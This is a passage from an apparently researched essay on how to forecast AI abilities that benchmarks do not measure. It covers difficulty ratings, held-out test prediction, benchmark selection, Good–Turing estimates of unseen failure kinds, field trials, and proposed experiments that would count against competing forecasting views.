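The ratings held up best on unfamiliar benchmarks, but 0.75 is far from certainty. The figure fell most for reasoning models, dropping from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the small number of benchmarks, which left many combinations of demands untested. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That appears to be the AUROC, not the percentage of correct predictions, and to come from an easier test that used new questions from familiar tasks.

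A forecaster could rate the job of running a research group for six months in the same way, but the prediction wouldn't be very useful. The program is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can't extrapolate. It would treat the job much like the hardest questions in its data, which the best models often answer correctly, so its forecast would probably be too optimistic. The questions are also text-only, and only about 300 of them could be used to measure how well models understand minds. The method assumes that the 18 scales include everything that makes a task hard, but the researchers acknowledge that the scales don't fully cover some abilities, such as navigation.

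Other researchers have since used the scales to track progress. They profiled 21 models and combined the 18 scales into ten groups. The best scores rose in roughly straight lines in nearly all the groups, and none had levelled off. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 in all seven groups that allowed a comparison. On most of the volume scale, each level represents about ten times as much human working time as the one below, so a straight line there implies exponential growth in task length, which METR also found.

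This is some evidence that no measured ability has stopped improving. But the best models now score above 5 in every group, and no question has a rating above 5, so those scores depend on the assumed shape of the curve. If a model answers 73% of level 5 questions correctly, its estimated ability is 6 if the curve's slope is 1 and 5.5 if the slope is 2. The analysis also didn't include Claude models or tasks that involve using tools. All its questions came from existing benchmarks, so it can't show whether abilities that benchmark makers avoid have improved too.

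### Predicting one test from the others

Another approach is to leave out an existing test, estimate each model's abilities from the remaining tests, predict its scores on the omitted test and compare them with its real scores. If the predictions are accurate for many tests, the method may also work for a test that nobody has written yet.

Kearns tried to predict scores on left-out sets of questions with the structured capabilities model, which treats an AI model's size as a cause of its abilities. The data came from 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects such as sarcasm and counting objects. Kearns left out each set in turn and estimated five abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out set to estimate how that set depended on the five abilities, and predicted the top 20% from the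 result, which is a bit like forecasting the scores of strong models from those of weak ones.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% of scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than size alone on all 19 sets, so scores on other tests clearly help. Its advantage over observational scaling laws is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and 19 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. One set, about sequences of events, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns found that the difference was not statistically significant.

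All 19 sets came from one benchmark and had the same format, which makes the missing set easier to predict. A single missing question is even easier to predict, because the remaining questions include similar ones. In the ADeLe results, word statistics did almost as well as ratings on new questions from familiar tasks but no better than guessing on new benchmarks, and leaving out only single questions would not have revealed that failure.

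A forecaster interested in research groups or law practices therefore needs to check a method by holding out a whole kind of task. One could fit the method to automatically graded tests alone and then predict the results of every hand-graded test, preferably for models newer than any in the data. This check would be difficult to pass, but it would resemble the inference forecasters actually make.

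Even a method that passed would depend on the untested ability being related to the tested ones as the left-out ability was. Like observational scaling laws, Kearns's method needs some models' scores on the missing test.

### Choosing tests that add something new

Evaluators can also miss less by choosing their tests more carefully. They start with the test whose scores best predict the scores on all the others, then repeatedly add the test that provides the most new information. This is usually a test whose scores are hard to predict from the tests already chosen.

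The four invented coding and writing tests used earlier to explain factor analysis show how much the choice of tests matters. One coding test alone accounts for 46% of the variation in all four. Adding the other coding test raises this only to 55%, while adding a writing test raises it to 82%.

Wang applied this method, with a slightly different measure of coverage, to 12 benchmarks and the stronger half of the models tested on them. Seven of the 12 were enough to cover 90% of the variation. When repeated on resampled data, the method chose four benchmarks nearly every time: MuSR (reasoning about stories), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU (academic knowledge). Sets chosen using models from one period kept at least 93% of their coverage on models from other periods.

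Choosing benchmarks carefully helps most when evaluators can run only a few. With two benchmarks, the chosen pair reproduced the full ranking of models clearly better than random pairs did (0.71 against 0.53, where 1 means an identical order). With seven, random sets did about as well as chosen ones.

The 90% refers only to the 12 benchmarks. If evaluators discovered ten more abilities, each unrelated to the benchmarks and as varied as one of them, the same seven tests would cover about 10.8 of 22 units of variation, or 49%. Wang also checked whether the method could identify which outside evaluations would change the rankings most. The correlation across 27 categories of human preference ratings was 0.38, which is weak evidence that it can.

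The method also assumes that scores other tests can't predict reflect a distinct ability. If someone added a fifth test that scored models by coin toss, the method would choose it third, after one coding test and one writing test, because no other test can predict a coin toss. Evaluators therefore need to run a test twice and check that the results are similar before they accept it as a new dimension. The method is also limited to existing tests. It can show that a proposed test of research judgement adds something new, but only after somebody has written the test and tried it on models.

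### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

A record of failures contains some information about failures that haven't happened yet. Suppose evaluators have watched an AI system fail 200 times and sorted the failures into kinds, and that 30 of the failures are of a kind seen only once. Now imagine removing each failure from the record in turn. In 30 of the 200 cases, the removed failure would be of a kind that the rest of the record doesn't contain. That suggests a chance of about 15% that the next failure will be of a new kind:

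$$\hat P(\text{new kind})=\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{30}{200}=15\%$$

Here *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of failures. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it. If ten other kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%.

The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing. There could be 30 that each cause one failure in 200, or 1,500 that each cause one in 10,000. Estimating how many new kinds will appear in *t* times as many further failures takes more information:

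$$\hat U(t)=tN_1-t^2N_2+t^3N_3-\dots$$

*N*<sub>2</sub> and *N*<sub>3</sub> are the numbers of kinds seen twice and three times. If we ignore kinds seen more than three times, the formula with counts of 30, 10 and 4 predicts 24 new kinds in the next 200 failures. For the next 2,000 failures, it gives 300 − 1,000 + 4,000 = 3,300, which is impossible because the new kinds would outnumber the failures. Researchers therefore use smoothed versions that give the later terms less weight.

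Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version to language models. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference websites, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem came up. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems came up rarely, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

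Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the data, and its estimates closely matched the true counts. But the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part, whereas the published totals come from extrapolating to 100 times as many answers. Some totals are also hard to believe as measures of knowledge, such as 1,331 theorems for a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method probably measures how varied a model's answers are as much as what it knows. The researchers also note that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

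The simple 15% estimate may be more useful for forecasting than the totals. Forecasters who add missing abilities to a trend by hand have to guess how much time to allow for gaps they haven't listed. If evaluators sorted AI's failures on real projects into kinds, the share of kinds seen only once would at least show whether their list was nearly complete. It wouldn't show how long a new kind of failure would take to fix or how much harm it would do. The share also depends on how finely evaluators divide failures into kinds.

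The estimate is valid only if future tasks come from the same source as past ones and failures are independent. Suppose half of next year's tasks come from a new field in which 60% of failures are of kinds not yet seen. If both fields produce equally many failures, the chance that a failure is of a new kind rises from 15% to about 38%, and nobody could have predicted this from the original 200. The source changes whenever developers release a new model or people start giving AI different work, as OpenAI's researchers may have done. A record of programming failures is therefore very weak evidence of how well an AI would run a law practice.

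### Watching AI do real work

The most direct method is to give AI the real job and watch how it does. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold some goods for less than they cost. With this method, nobody has to list the necessary abilities beforehand, because any that are missing show up in the work.

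Field trials can reveal effects that benchmarks miss, such as the slowdown among experienced programmers in METR's trial. Grading work by hand gives more detail about its quality, as in Epoch AI's tests with tasks from its own staff.

The main weakness of these studies is their small size. In the test of open-ended AI research, for example, experts rejected both of the agents' papers, but with only two attempts, the agents' true success rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

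Measuring progress takes many more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, evaluators need about 200 tasks in each round. If each attempt takes an expert five hours to grade, two rounds take 2,000 hours, or about $222,000 at the average rate that Mercor pays its experts. Reusing the same tasks, or grading on a scale instead of pass or fail, would considerably reduce the number of attempts needed. A large developer could easily pay for this, but a university group might not be able to.

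Observers also have to assume that their setting is typical. An office shop whose customers work for an AI company may get unusual requests, and staff who want a trial to succeed may quietly correct the AI's mistakes. Observers still can't measure some abilities because the work takes years, and others because it would be reckless to let an AI system try. Long trials also go out of date, since the developer may well have replaced the model by the end of a six-month trial.

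### Predictions that would count against each position

These methods could help settle the disagreement between the three positions if people committed to predictions beforehand. The thresholds suggested here are only examples, and supporters of each position should agree on their own thresholds before anyone sees the results.

Evaluators could run one experiment now. They would write 200 secret tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding which of several research projects to continue, and try them on models released over the past two years. The tasks should be easy enough for the oldest model to succeed at about 10% of them. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose that scores on comparable automatically graded tasks rose from 50% to 88% over the same period. Success on the secret tasks would rise from 10% to about 45% if the gain carried over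 in full, but only to about 15% if a quarter of it did.

A score below 20% for the newest model would count against the view that measured trends carry over to unmeasured abilities. A score above 35% would count against the view that a trend applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. A score in between would count against neither. Supporters of the second view could still argue that a high score came from developers separately training their models on similar judgement tasks.

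A developer could answer that objection by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks alone. Both versions would attempt the same secret tasks with the same tools. If the trained version gained at least three-quarters as much on the judgement tasks as on new automatically graded ones, measured on the S-shaped curve, it would be hard to argue that gains are limited to the kind of task developers train for. If it gained less than a quarter as much, people who extend trends to all white-collar work would have to explain why abilities such as judgement should improve as fast, since much of the recent progress comes from this kind of training.

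Neither experiment tests the practice of adding missing abilities to a trend by hand, because forecasters who do this can accept either result and adjust the gaps. To test it, they could publish dates for ten different outcomes they expect within three years, with a list of gaps and an 80% range for each date. Someone else would forecast the same outcomes with a simple rule that extends the benchmark trend and adds a fixed delay based on past cases. If the simple rule were more accurate on average, that would count against the method, because estimating each gap separately would not have improved the forecasts.

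As another check, about eight of the ten outcomes should arrive within their ranges. If the forecasts were independent and the ranges were right, the chance of four or fewer doing so would be less than 1%. But one general speed-up or slowdown could make many outcomes miss their ranges together, so evaluators should also record what caused each delay. If most of the long delays came from abilities that weren't on the lists, that would support the critics who expect new gaps to keep turning up.
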